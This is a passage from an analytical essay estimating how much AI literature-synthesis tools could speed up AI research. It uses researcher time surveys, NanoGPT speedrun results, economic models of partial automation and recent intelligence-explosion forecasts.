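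The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are not detailed enough to show how much of AI's contribution comes from literature synthesis. OpenAI's account of where its agents help is mostly about code, experiments, technical faults and the supervision of training runs. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. If a tenth of AI's contribution came from literature synthesis, that would have added 8 percent to the old pace. If it was a hundredth, the addition would be less than 1 percent. A tenth seems high to me for coding-heavy teams, but that is a guess with no measurement to support it.

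People who build such tools outside the frontier companies probably do even less to speed up research inside them. An OpenAI researcher with $2,400 of agent use a day has little need for Elicit or Asta. An outside tool would matter there mainly if it had something the company's own agents lacked, such as a better index of papers or a more reliable way to check claims, and the company copied it.

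## Whether reading the literature holds back AI progress

Premise 3 is that reading is what holds researchers back. They can use a reading tool every day even if this is false.

A slow or tedious task is a bottleneck only if improving it alone would noticeably speed up research. Suppose a researcher starts a three-day training run and reads papers for six hours while waiting. Even if the reading took no time, the result would still arrive on the third day. But if the researcher has to spend six hours fixing a bug before the run can start, fixing it faster brings the result forward. A half-hour literature search beforehand could also save all three days if it found a paper that had already answered the question.

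Reading can therefore delay research by using up hours that researchers need for something else, or by failing to turn up results that would have changed their plans. Surveys of working time measure only the first of these. What counts as a noticeable gain is a matter of judgement. A gain of one percent would be smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Anthropic, but most research managers would be glad of ten percent.

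### Where reading fits in the work

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Half had helped develop language models at frontier companies or leading open-source models. The interviewees' work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other work. Seven mentioned studying other work, which includes reading papers, studying code and attending talks. They typically meant a literature review early in a project. One interviewee starts anything new with a short review to check that it has not been done before.

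Engineering took far more of their time. All eight stressed how long it takes to write and debug code, and one guessed that debugging, broadly defined, made up 70 percent of coding time. Another had spent at least a month implementing versions of sparse attention from the literature. Sparse attention saves computation by having a model compare only some of the words in a text with each other. Finding the versions presumably took a small part of that month.

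Six of the eight also said that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, though this work seems to take little time. A badly chosen topic can spoil all the work that follows. Reading helps researchers choose, so it may matter more than one would expect from the time spent on it.

Coding agents have improved greatly since those interviews, which could make reading a larger share of researchers' work. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, 4 reading and 16 on other work. If agents cut the coding to 5 hours, the same research takes 25 hours, and reading rises from 10 to 16 percent of the total.

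Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier company more finely, into over sixty tasks. The list is modelled on O*NET, a database that economists use to study the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list to classify its agents' work. The list treats studying other people's work as analysis. Epoch AI rates every task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction.

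Literature review probably belongs at 2 or 3 on this scale, given how much checking the agents' reports still need. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scale is subjective. It also measures automation, not importance. AI could format every reference list perfectly, which would score a 5, without any new model arriving sooner.

### How many hours there are to save

If a task takes a share s of working time and a tool makes it free, the old amount of work fits into the remaining 1 − s. Output can then rise by a factor of

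1 / (1 − s)

If reading takes 10 percent of researchers' time, a tool that eliminated it would speed up their work by about 11 percent (1/0.9). This is the most that saved time could add, because it assumes that the tool's answers need no checking, and that researchers use every saved hour as productively as the others and never wait for anything else. A tool that halved reading time would add about 5 percent. Formal models of partial automation use the same reasoning.

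In a 2019 survey by the publisher Elsevier and the charity Sense about Science, researchers spent just over four hours a week searching for articles and more than five hours reading them, according to Research Information's *Avoiding extra sifts and longer shifts*. An older survey of more than 800 science and social-science academics implies about three hours of reading a week at most. The Scientist reports that they spent slightly more than 30 minutes on each article and read fewer than the 27 papers a month that researchers had reported in 2005.

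Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* describes a reader survey in which 347 scientists worked an average of 52 hours a week. We can use this average to turn hours into a share of working time.

| Work that becomes free | Hours a week | Share of a 52-hour week | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading articles (older survey) | 3 | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| Searching for articles (2019 survey) | 4 | 8 percent | 8 percent |
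| Searching and reading (2019 survey) | 9 | 17 percent | 21 percent |

The figure in the bottom row is probably too high for a real tool, because researchers would still want to read the papers their work depends on. Few of the people Elsevier invited replied (about 3 percent in the larger round), and those who did may have cared more than most about the literature. Elsevier also sells search tools, so it benefits from a finding that researchers struggle to search.

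A more recent survey in Scientific Computing World found similar figures: 69 percent of researchers spent at least three hours a week reviewing documents, and 19 percent spent over five hours reading to stay up to date. Of those who used AI, 56 percent said it saved them at least two hours a week. Two hours is about 4 percent of a 52-hour working week, and the savings may have come from writing or coding as well as reading.

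These surveys all cover science in general. Machine-learning researchers may read more than average because their field moves quickly, or less because they spend so much time on code. Software developers are an imperfect comparison, but they do similar engineering. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, meetings and communication took about 12 percent of the week, coding 11 percent and debugging 9 percent. Learning new technologies was among the activities that took the least time.

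Developers spend much of their time reading code. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study that followed 78 professionals for 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58 percent of that time working out what existing programs did. By the same formula, cutting that time to zero would more than double their output. An AI that explains a company's own code could therefore save far more time than one that summarises papers, at least for researchers who work much as developers do.

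### What researchers never find

The ceiling counts only the hours that researchers already spend. It leaves out what they would do differently if they knew more.

The economist Benjamin Jones calls one version of this problem the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers has to learn more before it can add anything new. People respond by training for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams, and in a 2009 paper Jones found signs of all three among American inventors. A survey of the working week would miss much of this burden, including extra years of study and ideas that specialists never have because the relevant result is in another field.

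Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, notes that research productivity has been falling for decades even as the number of researchers has grown. The burden of knowledge may be one reason, but researchers may also have made the easier discoveries first. Iyer thinks the bottleneck now is research taste, the judgement of what is worth pursuing. The burden of knowledge is probably lighter in machine learning than in older sciences because the field is young. New methods also quickly make old ones obsolete, so a newcomer can improve a language model without mastering the methods of the 1990s.

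Recent papers are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. In the ScholarQuest test, GPT-5.6-Sol found an average of about 1,095 candidate papers per research question. At half an hour each, reading them all would take about 550 hours, or more than ten 52-hour weeks. Most would turn out to be irrelevant, but a researcher can't be sure which ones without looking at them.

Researchers therefore run out of time to read before they run out of useful papers. Research Information reports that from 2011 to 2019 the number of articles they read fell by 10 percent, while the time they spent finding them rose by 11 percent. If reading became much faster, many would probably read more papers in the same hours. The time-share formula would miss this benefit, because it would come from better decisions rather than saved time.

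Avoiding duplicated work is one such benefit. Suppose one project in ten repeats something that a better search would have found. A team that avoided those projects could produce about 11 percent more new results without spending less time reading. The true rate of duplication is hard to measure because few people write up a project after learning that someone else has already done it. Some repetition is useful because it tests whether a published result holds up.

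Mathematics offers clear examples of results that went unnoticed. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, and began to collect them in 2023. On Bloom's website, "open" meant in practice that at least one mathematician had looked for a published solution and not found one.

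In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of these problems, and it referred him to an existing solution. According to Scientific American, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. One of the papers ChatGPT found was in German. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then deleted the post after mathematicians pointed out that the solutions were already in the literature. The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* reports that Bloom still called the finds "surprising and useful".

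Over the following months, AI tools helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, and Scientific American attributes most of that help to literature search. One solution was a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose author hadn't realised it settled the problem. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) describes this ability as searching by concept instead of keyword, across languages and obscure sources. OpenAI chose its examples to show where the model had been useful, but the Erdős finds are easy to verify.

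These cases show that experts can miss published answers to questions they care about. They are weaker evidence that such gaps slow a field down, since some of the solutions may have stayed hidden because hardly anyone needed them for further work. A forgotten proof also settles its question as soon as someone finds and checks it, whereas a machine-learning researcher who finds a forgotten training method still has to test it, because a method that worked on a small model in 2019 may do nothing for a large one today.

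### What papers leave out

Some of what AI researchers need to know isn't in any paper. One of Owen's interviewees dealt mainly with faults in large computing clusters, and said that a typical research paper wouldn't mention such work. Another had to reverse-engineer the design of a chip to write fast code for it. Papers also often leave out details needed to make their methods work. *Paper2Code* (2025) found official code for only 19.5 percent of the papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences in 2024.

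Computing power is the other obvious limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, but a company wouldn't pay so much for computing power if it already had plenty. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, also limits computing power rather than reading. Its AI researcher can search the web for papers freely but has only 40 hours on a graphics processor, and the instructions describe using those hours well as its main challenge.

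When experiments take little time or money, a researcher can sometimes skip the reading and just try things. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days. But easy experimentation can also expose a shortage of ideas. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents handle post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, for about $12,000 of computing. Once the agents could carry out experiments smoothly, the clearest remaining limit was that their ideas were too alike. Wider reading might fix that if the agents lacked material, but not if they had plenty and kept making the same choices.

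### Where the improvements came from in a training race

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, allows a closer look at the role of published ideas. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as they can on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times.

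In an April note, METR (2026) sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas that contestants imported directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of existing work contributed a factor of 3.0, and inventions made during the speedrun a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale imports account for about 55 percent of the progress and inventions for about 14 percent. One person did the sorting with help from an AI, and the boundaries between the categories are a matter of opinion.

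Contestants clearly benefited from using other people's work, but that doesn't mean they had trouble finding it. Many of the early records came from adopting techniques that were already standard in frontier research. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with 33 percent of later ones. A frontier developer has presumably adopted most of the standard techniques already, so it is more like the later contestants. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can tell how many published ideas contestants tried without success.

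### Giving agents the right idea

Zhao, Magka and colleagues at Meta (2025) used the speedrun to test whether knowing about an improvement is enough to reproduce it. In each of the 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, they gave agents the training code behind one record and asked them to match the next. In some runs the agents had to find the improvement unaided. In others they received one or more hints about what the human record-holder had changed: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language), a prose description, or a short imitation of a research paper.

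The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the human improvement cut training from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it recovered half.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the four models overall, recovered 40 to 43 percent with pseudocode, depending on how the agent organised its search. With prose it recovered 16 to 26 percent, and with the imitation paper 12 to 25 percent. Its best result, with all three hints together, was 46 percent.

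The hints told the agent exactly which idea would work, as a perfect literature search would. The agent still recovered less than half of the gain, and the hint format most like a deep-research report was among the least helpful. Extra reading sometimes made results worse. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software library that may have been too new for the models to know about. When Zhao and colleagues added an explanation of the library with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10 to 6 percent.

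Errors also accumulated when o3-mini had to build on its own code instead of the human record-holder's. It recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement, about 20 percent of the second and none of the third. Agents of that period struggled to replicate whole papers too; the best one scored 21 percent on the PaperBench test, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

These results concern models from early 2025, and a skilled engineer would probably have made better use of the hints. Newer agents are much stronger. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment from May in which agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 entered another version of the race, where the goal is to reach the target in the fewest training steps, mainly by changing the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers). The agents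 made about 10,000 runs, and Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

Failing to keep up with other people's work did hold the agents back here. They could see the methods that human contestants had proposed, and they needed new human records to keep improving. But neither agent reliably checked for new proposals once it had started. Claude found Contra-Muon, an important method that became part of its record-setting recipe, only because Claude had stopped working and looked again when it was restarted. When Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for autonomous research, required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

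An August experiment suggests that stronger models depend less on fresh reading. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models attempted the same kind of task without internet access. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, 82 percent of the way to the human record of 2,600. It went well past the May agents, even though they could consult other people's proposals. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. They had absorbed much of the literature in training, so they still had knowledge of what others had done.

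Most of the models had similar ideas, but the better ones differed in how they ran experiments. Weak models dropped promising ideas after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced, while strong models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. In a few extra runs, Prime Intellect gave models a tool for searching papers and found that they were slightly more creative without internet access. These runs are too few to settle the matter, but they give no sign that the models lacked published ideas.

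### A perfect summary overnight

A hypothetical laboratory suddenly gains a correct and complete summary of all published research, which it can use to answer any question about the literature instantly. The laboratory has enough computing power for 20 substantial experiments a month and has already planned this month's. Two repeat published work and would teach it nothing. Of the other 18, one in nine will produce a useful improvement, so the laboratory expects two improvements this month.

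On the first morning, the researchers check their plans against the literature and cancel the two duplicates. If they replace the duplicates with experiments of the same quality as the rest, they can expect 2.2 improvements instead of 2, or 11 percent more. Each researcher also saves several hours that week and spends them on debugging and designing later experiments.

By the end of the first week, they have a list of perhaps 30 published methods that nobody in the laboratory had considered. They can't test them all, because the computing cluster is still full, so the summary helps a lot only if it lets them choose better. If it raised the chance of success from one in nine to one in six, they could expect 3.3 improvements. The summary would include other people's results with each method, which are real evidence, though usually from smaller models. But access to papers doesn't guarantee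 good judgement, as the test by Wen and colleagues showed.

For the rest of the month, training runs take as long as before, and engineers spend their time on faults that no paper describes. The benefit shrinks in the second month because the laboratory has already used the best of the old discoveries it had missed, and each update now adds only one month's papers. Doubling the computing power would allow 40 experiments every month and about four improvements, if the staff could keep up. But it would cost far more than a literature tool, so the tool would be worth having even for a small gain.

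Premise 3 is therefore true only in a weak form. Researchers do lose time to the literature and miss useful results, but the surveys put the maximum gain from saved time at roughly 6 to 21 percent. For AI researchers who spend most of the week on code and experiments, a realistic tool would probably yield a gain of a few percent. Better choices of experiment could add more, especially for someone entering an unfamiliar area, and are the main reason the premise could turn out stronger than it looks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. The evidence on reading is more limited than most, but it suggests that AI researchers usually have more published ideas than they can test.

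## What partial automation does to the pace of research in formal models

If reading takes a tenth of a researcher's 40-hour week and a tool makes it ten times faster, the researcher saves about three and a half hours a week. Premise 4 is that this saved time raises the overall pace of research, and doesn't just make researchers wait longer for something else, such as computing power. Nobody has measured this for literature tools, but economists have models of what happens when a machine speeds up one part of a job, and several groups have adapted them to AI research.

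### How faster reading changes one researcher's output

A researcher's work can be divided into reading and everything else. Without an AI tool, the researcher spends a share s of working time on reading. The tool makes reading k times as fast, and the researcher can then choose a new share, x, of working time for reading. The researcher then completes kx units of reading and 1 − x units of other work.

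Economists often combine such inputs with a formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. Output is

Y = [s^(1/σ) · (kx)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)^(1/σ) · (1−x)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Without the tool, k is 1, the best choice of x is s, and output is 1. With the tool, the researcher does best when the last minute of reading adds as much as the last minute of other work, which happens when

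x / (1−x) = s·k^(σ−1) / (1−s)

Putting this value of x into the first formula gives output with the tool relative to output without it. This is the research multiplier for one researcher:

M = [s·k^(σ−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(σ−1))

Suppose s is 0.1 and k is 10. If σ is 2, M is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9, or 1.9. If σ is 0, M is 1 / (0.1/10 + 0.9), or about 1.10. The formula is undefined at σ = 1 because the exponent would require dividing by zero, but M approaches k^s, or about 1.26, as σ approaches 1.

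| σ | M if reading is twice as fast | M if it is ten times as fast | M if it is infinitely fast | Time spent reading when it is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 3 percent |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.26 | no limit | 10 percent |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.90 | no limit | 53 percent |

When σ is 0, every project needs reading and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher who has to check the literature once before each experiment gains nothing by checking it ten times, so the tool helps only by freeing time for more experiments. If reading were infinitely fast, this case would give the 11 percent ceiling on the value of saved time for someone who reads for a tenth of the week.

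When σ is 2, reading can often replace an experiment. Someone who wants to know how well a training method works on long texts could run 20 tests or find a paper that reports them. With a fast enough tool, they would look up most answers and spend more than half the week doing so. Companies could therefore learn something about σ by tracking the share of time their researchers spend on the literature as tools improve. That share will rise if σ is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

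For machine learning, σ is probably between 0 and 1, because researchers often have to repeat a small-model result on a large model, companies keep many results private, and no paper explains a fault in a company's own code. But the exact value matters less than the table may suggest. Researchers still have to check what the agents write, so today's tools probably don't make careful reading ten times as fast. If they make it twice as fast, the gain is 5 to 10 percent for every σ in the table.

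### Weak links

Data from software companies offer some evidence that faster work on one task can be held up at the next. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but software output rose by less. With coding agents, the bottleneck was code review, where reviews took longer, involved more comments and sent back a larger share of updates for revision. Literature reports could cause a similar delay, because someone has to check the claims that an experiment depends on.

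The economist Charles Jones compares this kind of production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites him for the point that, in AI research, if companies keep adding computing power to run AI models while human labour stays scarce, each addition helps less than the last.

On this view, improving the literature search does little if judgement or computing power is the bottleneck, but reading tools become more valuable as other tasks get faster. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, reading a tenth and everything else 40 percent, with σ at 0.5. Making reading ten times faster raises output by 15 percent. If coding has already become ten times faster, the same improvement in reading raises output by 25 percent, because reading now takes up a larger share of the researcher's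 time. This is probably the best reason to expect literature tools to matter more at frontier developers in 2027 than they did in 2024. The argument could fail if fast coding makes experiments so easy to run that researchers stop checking the literature first.

### What Anthropic's code output implies

Thomas Kwa used the same kind of model to interpret Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per contributor. Kwa assumes researchers used to spend half their time coding. If σ is 1, they still spend half their time coding, so coding must have become eight times as fast. M is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

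In Kwa's model, M hardly changes with other values of σ, because two effects nearly cancel out. If coding and other work are poor substitutes, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must have become far more than eight times as fast, but the extra code is worth less to them. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so eight times as much code implies a smaller increase in speed, but the extra code is worth more.

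The figure depends more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, the trial's central estimate, leaves about 4.4, which lowers M to 2.1. Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart for an undisputed result. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5.

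One could apply the method to reading. If researchers got eight times as much from the literature as before, and reading used to take a tenth of their time, M would be between 1.20 and 1.23 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. So even an increase as large as the one in Anthropic's code would imply a gain of only about a fifth. But nobody has a good measure of what researchers get from the literature. Counting the papers that agents open would be a worse measure than counting lines of code, since an agent can open many papers without telling the researcher anything new.

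### Faster researchers still need computing power

M describes researchers' labour, but progress on AI software also takes computing power for experiments. Tadepalli explains that researchers without it can't find out which of their ideas work, while computing power without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

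If computing power stays the same, a literature tool with an M of 1.10 speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.10^0.55, or about 5 percent. An M of 1.26 speeds it up by about 14 percent, and an M of 1.90 by 42 percent.

Software is also only part of AI progress, because companies train larger models and buy more data as well. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI coding tools made engineers 1.6 times as fast but raised the overall pace of AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent. The gain shrinks because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress. If that share is 70 percent, the literature tool with an M of 1.10 raises the overall pace by a little under 4 percent.

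Greenblatt's exponents assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company buys more of it per employee, and the size of that response indicates how easily the two can replace each other. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes.

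In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of a company's largest AI model instead of raw computing power. An hour on a chip has become cheaper relative to wages, but these experiments have become more expensive because frontier models keep growing and need more computing power. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

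The two results have opposite implications for premise 4. If the elasticity is 2.58, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing and choosing experiments more carefully, and knowing the literature should help with this. If the elasticity is zero and large experiments are the scarce input, making researchers faster does not speed up research.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is correct, and their data can't show which is. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is especially problematic for the second version, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance.

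Tadepalli argues that a company can also respond to faster researchers by buying more computing power. If it raised its research computing by 10 percent to match a 10 percent gain in labour, software progress would speed up by the full 10 percent. Only part of that speed-up would be due to the tool, because the rest would depend on the extra computing the company had to buy.

The gain from better choices isn't reduced by the exponent of 0.55, as the gain from saved time is, because a researcher who avoids a duplicate experiment or picks a more promising one gets more from the company's chips as well as from the working day. In the earlier example of a laboratory that cancels two duplicate experiments out of 20, the full 11 percent gain applies to software progress. To achieve the same result through saved time, a tool would have to make researchers about 21 percent more productive across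 all their work, even if they read for only a tenth of the week.

### Why a one-time gain fades

Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation adds the problem that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, using A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a company needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, because the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by that much. With research effort L, the rate of improvement is

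dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of improvement, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. If β is positive, each percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort than the one before. Efficiency growth then slows unless effort keeps rising.

A literature tool multiplies L once. Progress speeds up at first, but researchers reach the harder problems sooner, so the growth rate gradually returns to what it would have been without the tool. The company stays ahead of where it would otherwise be, but its lead stops growing.

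Suppose a company's research effort, counting both people and computing power, doubles every year. A tool with an M of 1.10 raises that effort by about 5 percent, so from then on the company has the effort it would otherwise have had 28 days later. The tool can therefore never put it more than 28 days ahead. With an M of 1.26 the limit is about ten weeks, and with an M of 1.90 it is about six months. If research effort grew more slowly, the lead could be longer.

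The same reasoning applies to larger gains. Cotra points out that AI has to provide more and more uplift just to keep Anthropic at its new pace. A tool that stayed as good as it was last year wouldn't sustain that pace.

### When progress can sustain its own acceleration

Deep-research agents keep improving, partly because each new language model makes them better. If better models speed up research, and that research produces better models, the speedup grows over time.

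Cunningham and colleagues state when this would be enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. They use elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of A on AI capabilities) × (effect of AI capabilities on dA/dt) > 1

The first term measures how much past improvements make new ones easier or harder, and equals 1 − β in Jones's model. The product measures the feedback loop through AI. Growth speeds up if the two add up to more than 1, stays constant if they add up to exactly 1, and otherwise slows down unless someone adds more inputs. If the first term were 0.4, for example, the loop would have to contribute more than 0.6 for growth to speed up.

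This condition can be applied to a tool that only helps with reading. In the multiplier formula, making reading 1 percent faster raises a researcher's output by x percent, where x is the fraction of time they currently spend reading. If that fraction is 10 percent, the gain is equivalent to 0.1 percent more labour, or 0.055 percent more software progress with Greenblatt's exponent. So even if reading speed rose in step with algorithmic efficiency, the loop would contribute only about 0.055 towards the total. If σ is 0.5, researchers spend only 3 percent of their time reading once it is ten times as fast, and the contribution falls below 0.02. The contribution shrinks as the tool improves unless reading can replace much of the other work.

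The full loop, which includes coding and everything else, is much stronger than the loop through reading alone. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Using engineers' reports, they estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9 percent per point, and they thought it was rising. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15 percent to a factor of 4.0. If reading became ten times faster over the same ten points, the speedup would contribute about 1.4 percent per point at σ = 0.5.

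The calculation is rough and predates METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which suggests the loop may now be stronger. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as showing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence against the most pessimistic view of substitution, although Anthropic removed much of what METR relied on.

Weak links also don't rule out very large gains. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that bottleneck arguments usually depend on a low elasticity of substitution, and that an economy with some tasks left to humans could still see enormous temporary growth. Under the multiplier formula with σ at 0.5, infinitely fast AI that did 90 percent of research work would raise researchers' output 100-fold. If it did only 10 percent, output would rise by 23 percent. Most of the danger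 in these models therefore comes from automating nearly all research work, of which literature synthesis is a small part.

### Where literature work enters the forecasts

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early attempt to forecast formally how automation speeds up AI research. In the model, as developers gain computing power and better algorithms, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up the next round of improvements. Literature synthesis would be one of the earlier research tasks to be automated. The effect on the pace of research would depend on the task's weight in the model and on how much the tasks not yet automated limited overall progress.

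*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement that such models often combine. AI can do the tasks it already does with less computing power, such as producing the same report with a tenth as much, or it can learn tasks that only humans could do before, such as recognising which old result a project needs. Tasks in this model are poor substitutes for one another, so producing reports more efficiently soon stops helping unless the human share of the work shrinks too. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of that would stop the process.

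At Forethought, Davidson now studies a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, summarises the condition with a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Once AI does all the research, better software acts as additional research labour. If r is above 1, each doubling of inputs produces more than one doubling of efficiency, and progress accelerates. In Davidson's illustration, efficiency rises steeply within five to eight months of full automation. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows. Whitfill and Wu derive the same condition for an explosion, r above 1, when labour can easily replace computing power. If labour and large experiments are poor substitutes, an explosion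 requires new ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which is much less plausible.

One objection is that companies may overestimate r because many algorithms work better on larger models. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had tested the new algorithms at the 2025 size, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The lower figure is relevant because hardware would stay fixed during a software explosion.

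Davidson considers the correction small because companies probably measure progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much. In the example, however, the number of doublings falls by about a quarter. That would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Whether the correction matters depends on how close the true value of r is to 1, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

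Literature tools have little effect on r, because after full automation AI does all the research, including the reading. Before then, a better tool might bring full automation forward, but only by a limited amount, as with any other one-time gain.

### The AI Futures Project's sudden revision

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a more detailed model. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tied this model to coding uplift, the speed-up that software engineers get from AI. They tracked the uplift minus one, so going from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling, as does going from 2 to 3. They extrapolated this to the point where a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Faster literature reviews would barely affect that measure.

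In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR's assessment. They calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

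They used several methods to reach these dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a lower estimate for May made the median date later.

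The methods give fairly similar results, but they aren't independent. Most extend the same recent acceleration, and the 1.7 is based on METR's uncertain estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, and they haven't worked out why their earlier model missed the change. But even the simple trends, which don't include any further speed-up from automation, point to 2027 or 2028.

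In this formal model, reading would affect the pace of research mainly through research taste. Literature agents have a weak record on taste, since access to papers alone didn't help a general-purpose AI model predict which idea would work. The formal model is therefore consistent with a very fast takeoff in which literature tools contribute almost nothing on their own.

Computing power has a much larger effect than literature tools. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes that companies limit the share of computing power they spend on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. That is about 13 times the 28-day lead from a literature tool with an M of 1.10, although the two figures come from different models.

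### Kaplan on algorithms and computing power

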